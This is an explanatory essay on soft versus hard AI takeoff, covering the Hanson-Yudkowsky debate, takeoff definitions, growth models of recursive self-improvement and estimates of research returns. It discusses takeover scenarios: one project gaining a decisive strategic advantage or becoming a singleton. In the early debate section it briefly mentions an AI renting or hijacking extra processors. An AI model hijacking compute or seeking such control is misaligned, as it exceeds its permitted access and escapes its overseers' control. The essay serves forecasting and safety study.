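# Soft and hard AI takeoff: a multi-year transition among many AIs compared with one rapid self-improvement event

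## What soft and hard takeoff mean

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far exceeds them. A hard takeoff takes hours to months, too fast for governments, companies or courts to respond. A soft takeoff takes years or longer and changes the world a good deal along the way. People who study the future of AI have disagreed for almost two decades about which to expect, partly because they have different mechanisms in mind and use the same terms to mean different things.

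In the usual picture of a hard takeoff, a single project builds an AI that programs well enough to improve its own design. The improved version is a better programmer, so it finds further improvements, and within days the AI goes from unremarkable to more capable than everyone else put together. Outsiders may notice nothing until the process is over. In the usual picture of a soft takeoff, many companies use AI to build better AI, sell it to customers, copy one another's methods and buy components from one another. Each year the machines do more of the work. After several years they far exceed people, but there are many of them, with many owners, and the change is too gradual to date to a particular month.

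Soft and hard takeoff both involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The word "self" is a little misleading, since the process does not require one program to edit its own code. It also occurs when people at a company use its models to help design their successors. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of competing usages, describes a continuum that follows from the work of Eric Drexler, who expects future AI to consist of many specialised services. The continuum runs from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself, with almost no outside help. Ordinary technological progress lies near the first end, and takeoff within a single project lies near the second.

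### From Good's argument to the 2008 debate

The classic statement of the idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," so he did not mean this only as a warning.

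The argument for self-improvement includes no timescale. A machine better than any human at designing machines could presumably produce a better design, but whether that takes an afternoon or a decade depends on how hard the next design is. The argument is equally compatible with one such machine and with a thousand.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, tried to fill both gaps in a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also records a second, live debate in June 2011 and a further post by Hanson in 2014. "Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff, apparently from the sound of something going up very quickly.

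Yudkowsky noted that natural selection built human brains, which then built science and technology, with each discovery opening the way to others. Yet modern engineers have much the same brain as the first farmers. An AI that redesigned its own way of thinking would also improve the mind making the discoveries. In the post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he compared this change to moving from a constant investment in bonds to one whose returns buy more bonds. He argued that such a process should either stall or accelerate rapidly. For it to advance at a pace that people find comfortable, the returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. He called this the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought it unlikely.

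Yudkowsky gave other reasons why takeoff could be hard, besides the self-improvement loop. An AI making slow progress on a thousand processors might rent or hijack many more, and every later improvement would then run on all of them. Processors perform billions of steps a second while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times, so whoever found the right program might bring high-grade thought to computer speed in one jump. He also thought the modest anatomical difference between chimpanzees and humans "lightly" suggested that general intelligence has a threshold. He argued that one mind would outrun many because four chimpanzees do not add up to a human, and a thousand scientists communicating in words cannot connect what they know as one mind that had read everything could.

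Yudkowsky had said that nobody could calculate the trajectory of a hard takeoff, so a reader of the post asked how he could rule out one that took six months. He replied that an astronomer may be unable to say exactly where an asteroid will go and still estimate the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth. This is a fair answer, but it assumes that the possible speeds span an enormous range and that human timescales cover only a tiny part of it. The post gives little independent reason to think so. Another reader observed that Yudkowsky's compound-interest equation accepts any growth rate and doesn't define a boundary between fast and slow.

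Hanson's reply began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which keeps its inventions to itself, uses its tools to improve its tools, and plans to emerge only when it can undercut most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a wide community of builders and users.

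Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way. He pictured many developers with real customers, mostly keeping to common standards and sharing what he called content, the many small modular parts of a system. If AI improves mainly by gathering more and better content, the whole sector may grow very quickly while no project gets far ahead of the others. A single project could get far ahead only if a system's overall design, or architecture, mattered a great deal and someone could find powerful architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, and Hanson thought even this was nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world.

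Yudkowsky was flabbergasted by the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI, and he has the stronger argument here, because Engelbart's tools never did any of the inventing. One failed project is also weak evidence. But his objection doesn't refute the more general point about small insights, which both debaters came to treat as central. Yudkowsky wrote that he had asked himself how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail. If progress comes mostly from a handful of ideas, one group can find them first and keep them to itself. If it comes from accumulated detail, a group that works in secret loses access to most of what it needs.

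### Durations and doublings

Later authors tried to define the terms more precisely. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. He measured from the point when a system is roughly at human level to what he called strong superintelligence, an intellect vastly greater than that of all contemporary humanity combined. He divided takeoffs this way because over decades governments can react and engineers can test each slightly stronger system before building the next, while over a few days neither can do much.

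A multi-year takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's scheme, although most people who discuss takeoff would call it soft or slow. LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, defines a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades and a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months. A six-month takeoff is therefore hard by LessWrong's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

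Calendar definitions also need clear endpoints, which are hard to find. AI is likely to pass people in some skills long before others, so no particular day marks "human level". Tobias Baumann therefore proposed tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra writes that the people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year or two disproportionately have a mild version of it in mind. They start timing the takeoff early, so they overstate how long they expect it to last.

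In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) did not use endpoints. He contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across many groups, and proposed an economic test to distinguish them. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast.

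A slow takeoff in this sense would be much faster than the word "slow" suggests. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the totals are as follows.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
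| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output doubles within year 5. Over the four years before that, it rises from 101.2 to 200, just short of doubling. If human output grew by 1% a year instead of staying constant, total output would more than double over those four years. So this economy meets the test for a slow takeoff. Someone living in it would see ordinary-looking growth in year 1 and a doubling of output in year 5.

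"Slow" in Christiano's sense also means that the large effects come sooner. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, so if many people are trying to build an extremely capable AI, someone will first build a somewhat less capable one, which will already transform the economy and military power. In the fast alternative he described, weaker systems matter little by comparison, and growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30%. If the most powerful systems arrive on the same date in both cases, the world just before that date is far stranger in the slow case, which is why Christiano drew his slow curve above his fast one.

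The claim that a slow takeoff brings change earlier assumes that superintelligence arrives on the same date in both scenarios. Yudkowsky objected that this date is itself part of the disagreement. On the graph he considers correct, the slow line starts rising a little before the fast one peaks and reaches the same height later. Cotra, who compared her own scenarios using a common starting date, concedes in a footnote that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect it to begin later. The claim is best read as a comparison under the same-date assumption, not as a forecast that a slow takeoff would reach superintelligence first.

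Yudkowsky also rejected the description of his own view. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, with no year of 3,000% growth beforehand. An economic test can hardly measure a takeoff like that. Output also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, not just on what AI can do. If laboratories improved their systems steadily for ten years while businesses barely used them, and output then shot up, that would count as a fast takeoff under the test.

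Cotra prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, happen in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of science. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while batteries, materials and spacecraft hardly change, and then delivers centuries of advances within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the self-improvement loop has to include factories and other physical work, so the change is visible earlier and takes years. She suspects that most people who are sceptical of the dangers expect neither kind of takeoff, and think that automating science will speed it up modestly or merely keep it from stagnating.

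### How long, how smoothly and among how many

The labels "hard" and "soft" combine how long a takeoff lasts, how smooth it is and how many actors matter in it. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, treats these separately and adds another variable, how similar the AI systems are to one another.

A takeoff is smooth, or "continuous" in the catalogue of definitions, if it roughly follows what people would have predicted by extrapolating past progress. Such a takeoff can still be very fast. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a lump of plutonium just past the point at which its chain reaction sustains itself on prompt neutrons alone. Its neutron output can double in a tenth of a second and deliver a fatal dose before anyone can take a breath, but the curve has no jump. Progress can also be slow without being smooth, if a field advances through a few startling breakthroughs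 with years of little movement between them. The prediction depends on which stretch of the past people extrapolate; someone who projected the eighteenth century forward, for example, would have missed the industrial revolution.

Hanson's forecast is the best example of a fast takeoff with many actors. In his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, he guessed that the world economy would come to double every week to month, compared with about every sixteen years at the time. He expected the transition to that rate to last several years. This is very fast growth, though people often classify his view as "slow" because he argued against Yudkowsky. In his forecast, no single firm or machine pulls far ahead of the rest, because they all grow together by trading and copying. People might still fall behind. Yudkowsky pointed out to Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun each other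 than that AIs as a group will not outrun humanity.

A slow takeoff can also end with one winner. CeSIA describes how this could happen if more computing power reliably yields better AI. An organisation with a large enough share of computing power could build better systems, use them to design better chips and training methods, attract more investment, and buy more computing power again. This could take fifteen years, with every stage reported in the newspapers, and still leave the leader too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

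Such a winner might become a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level that no rival can overrule. A singleton can be one AI, one state, or a union of many parties bound by an agreement they cannot break. The opposite is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers exist and none can impose its will on the rest. A takeoff among many AIs could in principle end in either outcome.

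The length of a takeoff and the number of AIs involved tend to go together, which is why many writers use one word for both. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, expects a slow takeoff to leave the outcome mostly to the usual political and economic competition, apart from a few very large actors such as the American and Chinese governments. The two are connected because the effect of a lead depends on its size relative to the length of the takeoff. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasts a weekend, the leader finishes before the rival begins and may hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world if it chooses. If the takeoff lasts six years, six months is only a twelfth of that time, and the rival spends nearly all of it close behind.

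## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

The length of a takeoff depends heavily on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner or later. Better AI can do more research, but research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in which progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps doubling. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the third takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months.

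Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. The workforce doubles each time in both cases, so progress speeds up if the work needed for the next doubling rises by less than a factor of two, and fades if it rises by more.

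### The growth equation

Economists have a more general version of this example. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and lower when researchers duplicate one another's work or get in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can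 achieve.

If the research workforce stays constant and β is above zero, percentage growth keeps falling. This is normal in industry. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort to sustain steady growth, and historical estimates for software suggest the same.

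Automation changes this because the software then supplies the researchers. Suppose AI does all of the research, with no tasks left over for people. Research effort L is then computing power C multiplied by efficiency A, since doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C · A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, everything in front of A is a constant, k, and the equation becomes dA/dt = k · A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If p is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. Doublings get faster if p is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

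The exponent p is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. People who study takeoff usually express this condition through the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In steady growth, r equals λ/β, because each doubling of effort multiplies percentage growth by 2^λ and each doubling of efficiency divides it by 2^β, so efficiency must double λ/β times to offset one doubling of effort. When r is above 1, fully automated research makes AI progress keep speeding up even if computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

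Ord's paper uses r for the exponent called p here. The exponent and the returns to research cross 1 at the same point, but elsewhere they usually differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the returns to research are 2 and the exponent is 1.5. Two fields with the same returns to research can also accelerate at different rates. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the returns are again 2, but the exponent is only 1.25.

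The following table gives the time in months for successive doublings when the first takes six months.

| Exponent p | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 35 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 20.9 | 121 |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024. With p at 1.2, this takes about three years, and all the later doublings would fit into the following twelve months. The curve reaches infinity at about month 46, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People in the field generally expect something the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit, to take over first.

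With p at 0.8, progress fades, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in ten years with no extra chips. The rows are hard to tell apart early on because the second doubling takes five to seven months in all of them. Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy, so a process near the borderline could speed up or fade without anyone being able to predict which.

Efficiency is also a narrow measure of progress. A thousandfold gain lets a company run a thousand times as many copies of the same AI researcher, but it doesn't make any of them more intelligent. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and points out that nobody has yet modelled an intelligence explosion properly. He treats the equation as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on making their successors more intelligent if that were more productive. But he doubts that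 unlimited computing power would make present methods good at everything, particularly work with no clear rule for grading answers.

### Yudkowsky's case for rising returns

People argued about whether returns are high enough long before anyone tried to measure them for AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast his debate with Hanson as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself. He compared the possibilities to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out. If it leads to very slightly more than one, the reaction can grow slowly enough for people to control it. If it leads to many more without delay, the result is a bomb. The steady growth of the world economy corresponds to the middle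 case, and Yudkowsky said Hanson expected AI to stay there.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosive case was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If intelligence became steeply harder to improve as it rose, the later step should have taken far longer. Natural selection also produced large gains despite being very inefficient, since it works through random mutation and without foresight.

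He then imagined a mind moving up the same difficulty curve by improving itself, so that each gain in ability would speed up the next. As in his keyhole argument of 2008, such a mind should either get stuck or improve rapidly, and he added that even the few minds making slow, steady progress would be moving towards the region of rapid progress. He also saw no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just past the human level. Human brains evolved for other purposes, and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

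Yudkowsky also set out the opposing view, that many problems require searching a space of possibilities that grows exponentially, so exponentially more effort brings only a linear gain. An AI that invests work w might improve by about log w, and reinvesting that gain would add almost nothing. On this view, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one, and even he would find that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

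*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that AI researchers can find each idea only once and have already used up some of the easiest gains. For instance, they have removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each further improvement then takes more effort.

It is hard to settle this with examples such as chess, because the apparent returns to computing power depend on how playing strength is measured. Returns appear to diminish under the standard measure, the Elo rating, which rises only linearly as a chess program's computing power grows exponentially. But Ord explains that the Elo scale is itself logarithmic, so a fixed number of extra points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor. Measured by those odds, playing strength rises as a power of computing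 power, which is much faster than logarithmic growth.

Better software can also improve performance without better hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, the chess computer Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached about 3,200 with roughly a fifth of the computing power.

The evolutionary argument has a serious gap, because elapsed time is only a rough measure of how much selection occurred. Yudkowsky acknowledged that selection pressure probably increased over hominid history. If it did, later gains in intelligence could have been harder to achieve than earlier ones without taking longer. He also accepted that the difficulty curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers almost certainly differ. A fairly smooth path from *Australopithecus* to humans is therefore weak evidence about the path from a good AI programmer to a better one.

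Most of the sceptics' examples show only that ideas get harder to find, which means β is above zero. Progress fades only if β is also larger than λ. A workforce that doubles with every doubling of efficiency can overcome a good deal of extra difficulty. Truly logarithmic returns would be enough to make progress fade, but the history of computer chips is evidence against them as a general rule. Intel's investment of money and researcher-hours grew exponentially, and the power of its chips grew at a faster exponential rate. With logarithmic returns, chips would have improved only linearly.

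### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson tried to replace such analogies with a number by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They rely most on an analysis of computer vision by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and arrived at a central estimate of 1.4 for r. Eth and Davidson also report estimates for other kinds of software.

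| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of training data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure, 4, is the roughest, and Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about it. It is the 28% yearly efficiency gain of the typical family of algorithms on large problems, divided by the yearly growth of around 7% in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The computer vision estimate is better founded, but its range includes values both below and above 1. If researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1), the range corresponds to exponents from 0.75 to 1.58, which extends beyond both the fading and the accelerating rows of the table of doublings.

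Eth and Davidson then adjust for two kinds of progress that the data leave out. First, developers improve a model after its main training by training it further on particular tasks or connecting it to tools. These gains multiply the gains from better training, and including them might raise r by up to a factor of two. Second, some new abilities do not show up as efficiency, and including these might raise r by another factor of two. With both adjustments, the range for the recent past is about 1 to 4.

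But computing power grew throughout that period, and Eth and Davidson are asking what happens when it stops growing. Researchers would then have fewer chips for experiments than the historical trend implies. Past researchers may also have found many easy ideas only because each larger generation of computers let them test methods that earlier computers couldn't run. To account for these effects, Eth and Davidson lower the range to roughly 0.5 to 2.

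Progress differs greatly between the two ends of that range. Suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes one month, as in Eth and Davidson's illustration, and that researchers do not duplicate work. With r at 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, so the fourth would finish after 15 months. With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would take less than three and a half months in total. Progress can be fast at first even if it is slowing. With r at 0.7, the first five doublings would take a little under a year and improve software about thirtyfold, which they think may be similar to the current yearly improvement from software, hardware and extra spending combined.

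Several problems make the estimates less reliable than the ranges suggest. The two upward adjustments are judgements rather than measurements. The computer vision data concern the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to use one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that nobody knows how similar the returns are for these two kinds of efficiency. It also argues that growing computing power probably biased past estimates upwards, because some of the progress attributed to researchers depended on extra chips. Economists have also tested these growth models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

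The literature also contains less independent evidence than the number of papers would suggest. Davidson and Houlden say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that their analysis and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on one set of estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

This makes self-sustaining acceleration a serious possibility, but the data do not show that it is more likely than not. Even if r rose above 1, it could not stay there forever. Software on fixed hardware must have some physical limit, and r must fall to zero as AI approaches it. Eth and Davidson see little reason to expect that limit to be just above the level of the first AI that can automate its own research, because human brains are unlikely to be close to the best possible design. If they are right, acceleration could continue through many doublings before it faded.

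### Improvement in steps

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if each new idea immediately made every AI researcher better. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a new model before that model can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He argues that whether growth can run away to infinity depends more on the generation time than on the size of each improvement.

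To see why, suppose that A starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. Now suppose that it grows in steps instead, one per unit of time, and each step adds the square of the current level. A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is faster than any exponential growth, because the percentage gain keeps rising. But A is finite on every date, because it has grown in a finite number of steps, each adding a finite amount.

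In the usual equation, progress is proportional to A^p, and any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, with A reaching infinity in finite time. Other continuous-time equations allow faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. If progress is proportional to A · log A, for instance, A grows as an exponential of an exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord initially regarded such cases as a curiosity, but they become the default when improvement comes in steps. He gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This pattern could continue indefinitely without producing a singularity, although someone familiar with the usual models might expect one.

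A real runaway, or singularity, would need infinitely many trips round the self-improvement loop in a finite time. Ord proves that this happens only if two conditions both hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough for their total to be finite, and the improvements must add up to more than any fixed limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 2. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly. A million trips take only about 14 units of time, but the total eventually passes every limit, so infinitely many trips can't be completed in a finite time. Even gigantic improvements on each trip would not then produce a singularity. If the generation times do shrink fast enough, even small and diminishing improvements can produce one, provided their sum has no limit.

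Ord's clearest illustration comes from Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist who wrote about the timescale of AI in 1985. In it, computer speeds double every two years while people do the engineering, and then AI running on those computers takes over the engineering. The first doubling takes two years. The AI engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and the series ends in a singularity after four years. Yudkowsky used a version in which the first doubling takes 18 months and speed reaches infinity after 36. He did not trust the figures, but thought that engineers who could speed themselves up should progress much faster than those who could not.

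In practice, each generation of chips has needed more researchers and more money than the last, and a factory needs time to produce a new design however quickly the engineers think. If no generation could take less than three months, the first four doublings in Solomonoff's schedule would still take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later doubling would take three months too. After four years, computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed would rise sixteenfold every year, which is exponential growth, though very fast.

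Ord thinks the self-improvement loop very likely has some minimum generation time. Inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out if the model itself did not change. He therefore sketches a takeoff that begins with exponential growth at a human pace. Growth accelerates as automation shortens the loop, settles into a much faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and levels off as AI nears some limit.

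Ord's theorem rules out a singularity in such a world, but it still allows a hard takeoff, because AI could improve a thousandfold within a year without a singularity. If a generation takes four months, there are three in a year, and each has to improve AI tenfold. If a generation takes a week, an improvement of about 14% each time is enough. Ord similarly points out that AI that made research ten times as fast would deliver a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the growth curve never changed.

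The most obvious obstacle to a short generation time for AI software is training. A leading developer may need months of continuous computing to train its most powerful model from scratch. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computing power into the new model. By repeating this, it could make each training run shorter than the last.

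Davidson (2025), in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that if software progress would accelerate without retraining, it would still accelerate with retraining, but more slowly. In his spreadsheet model, an explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining when the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long when it lasts 30 days. Except under very extreme assumptions, the whole process takes more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second. He describes the research as rough and has limited confidence in the method. If the results are about right, retraining would lengthen a takeoff from a few months to most of a year or longer.

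A takeoff over a few days would then require AI that could greatly improve itself between training runs. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff depended on this kind of gain, from an AI that rewrote its own code or obtained more computers without waiting for new factories. Eth and Davidson think that better scaffolding, brief additional training or direct changes to an existing model might make such gains possible. Nobody has shown that these methods can keep producing large improvements for long while the underlying model stays the same.

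## People as the limit inside AI research

The returns to research, r, determine whether progress speeds up once AI does all of the research. Until then, people do part of the work, which can limit overall progress. Amdahl's law describes this limit. Suppose an experiment takes 100 hours of work, of which AI can do 90 and a person has to do ten. If AI works ten times as fast as a person, the experiment takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours, so it goes about five times as fast. If AI works a hundred times as fast, the experiment takes 10.9 hours. Even if AI needed no time, the ten human hours would remain, so the speedup can never exceed tenfold.

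If AI does a share p of a job n times as fast, the whole job goes 1/(1 − p + p/n) times as fast. Similarly, a laboratory whose staff finish their own tasks four times faster tends to produce research less than four times faster because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, labour is only part of what research needs.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, but a laboratory can adapt. It can move people from the tasks AI has taken over to the tasks that remain, or run many more experiments and plan each one less carefully. Economists' models of automation allow for such adjustments.

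### Weak links

These models depend on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is close to 0, a process needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels, and extra wheels are useless without more engines. As σ rises, plenty of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. But as long as σ is below 1, the scarcest input still limits output, which stays finite even if machines do some of the tasks infinitely well.

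In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to research. They started from the economist William Baumol's observation that industries that improve quickly often shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their main model of research, a single round of automation permanently raises the level of output but does not change the long-run growth rate, because the remaining human tasks again limit it.

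The result is different if automation continues. If machines take over a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year, then after 22 years people do only about a tenth of the original tasks, so the same researchers can put ten times as much effort into each. Aghion and colleagues found that this makes growth permanently faster, but still steady. With σ below 1, they got explosive growth only when machines did every task.

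Making AI better at the tasks it already does also brings less benefit over time. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between machines and people. If 40% of the budget goes to machines, making them 1% more productive speeds up research by 0.4%. Better machines do their tasks more cheaply, so their share of the budget falls and the next 1% improvement speeds up research by less. The share rises again when machines become able to do more tasks.

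In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti looked for this pattern in American economic history. They call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". They estimate that machines have improved at a given task at least three percentage points a year faster than people have, but that most productivity growth came from giving machines more tasks. If American businesses had used machines only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950, they would have missed 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with all the later improvements in machinery.

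Their figures depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks each industry had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people across private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The reasoning about weak links still holds, but the size of the historical effect is uncertain.

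In a simpler calculation, Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines become infinitely productive at cognitive work that now accounts for a third of the economy. The gain in total output depends heavily on σ. It is only 18% when σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, but 50% when σ is 0.5 and more than 200% when σ is 0.75. The calculation holds everything else fixed, so people whose work the machines take over don't move to the remaining tasks.

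Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth as machines gradually take over tasks in production and research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income reaches infinity before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth takes off only when the last weak links disappear. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, identifies weak links as the main reason economists expect much less growth than AI researchers do.

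But AI could take over nearly all the work in a software laboratory while people still did most of the work elsewhere in the economy, such as in kindergartens and on building sites. The economy-wide simulations are therefore of little use for estimating how long people will limit the speed of AI research.

### A ceiling on research output

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research centre GovAI, applied the weak-link idea to AI research itself in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The usual growth equation treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks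 that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

His imaginary laboratory has a fixed number of researchers, L, and a fixed stock of chips. It assigns people and chips to tasks in whatever way produces the most research. If a is the share of tasks that AI can do, research output can never exceed

L · (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

however much work the AI does. To see where this comes from, suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and its work is unlimited. The researchers then concentrate on the human-only tasks, the tenth that AI cannot do, and put ten times as much effort into each. If σ is close to 0, output rises tenfold, the same limit as in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, abundant AI work also makes up for part of the shortage of human work. This multiplies output by about another 37, so the ceiling is roughly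 370 times what the researchers could do alone.

The following table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what people could produce without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 134,000 |

Nobody has measured σ for the tasks of AI research. Tadepalli takes his value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy. The closest evidence he cites is a set of estimates of how well computing power for training and experiments can replace researchers. They range from about zero to 2.6, depending on which computing power is counted. At 90% automation, the ceiling could plausibly be ten or several hundred, and if σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

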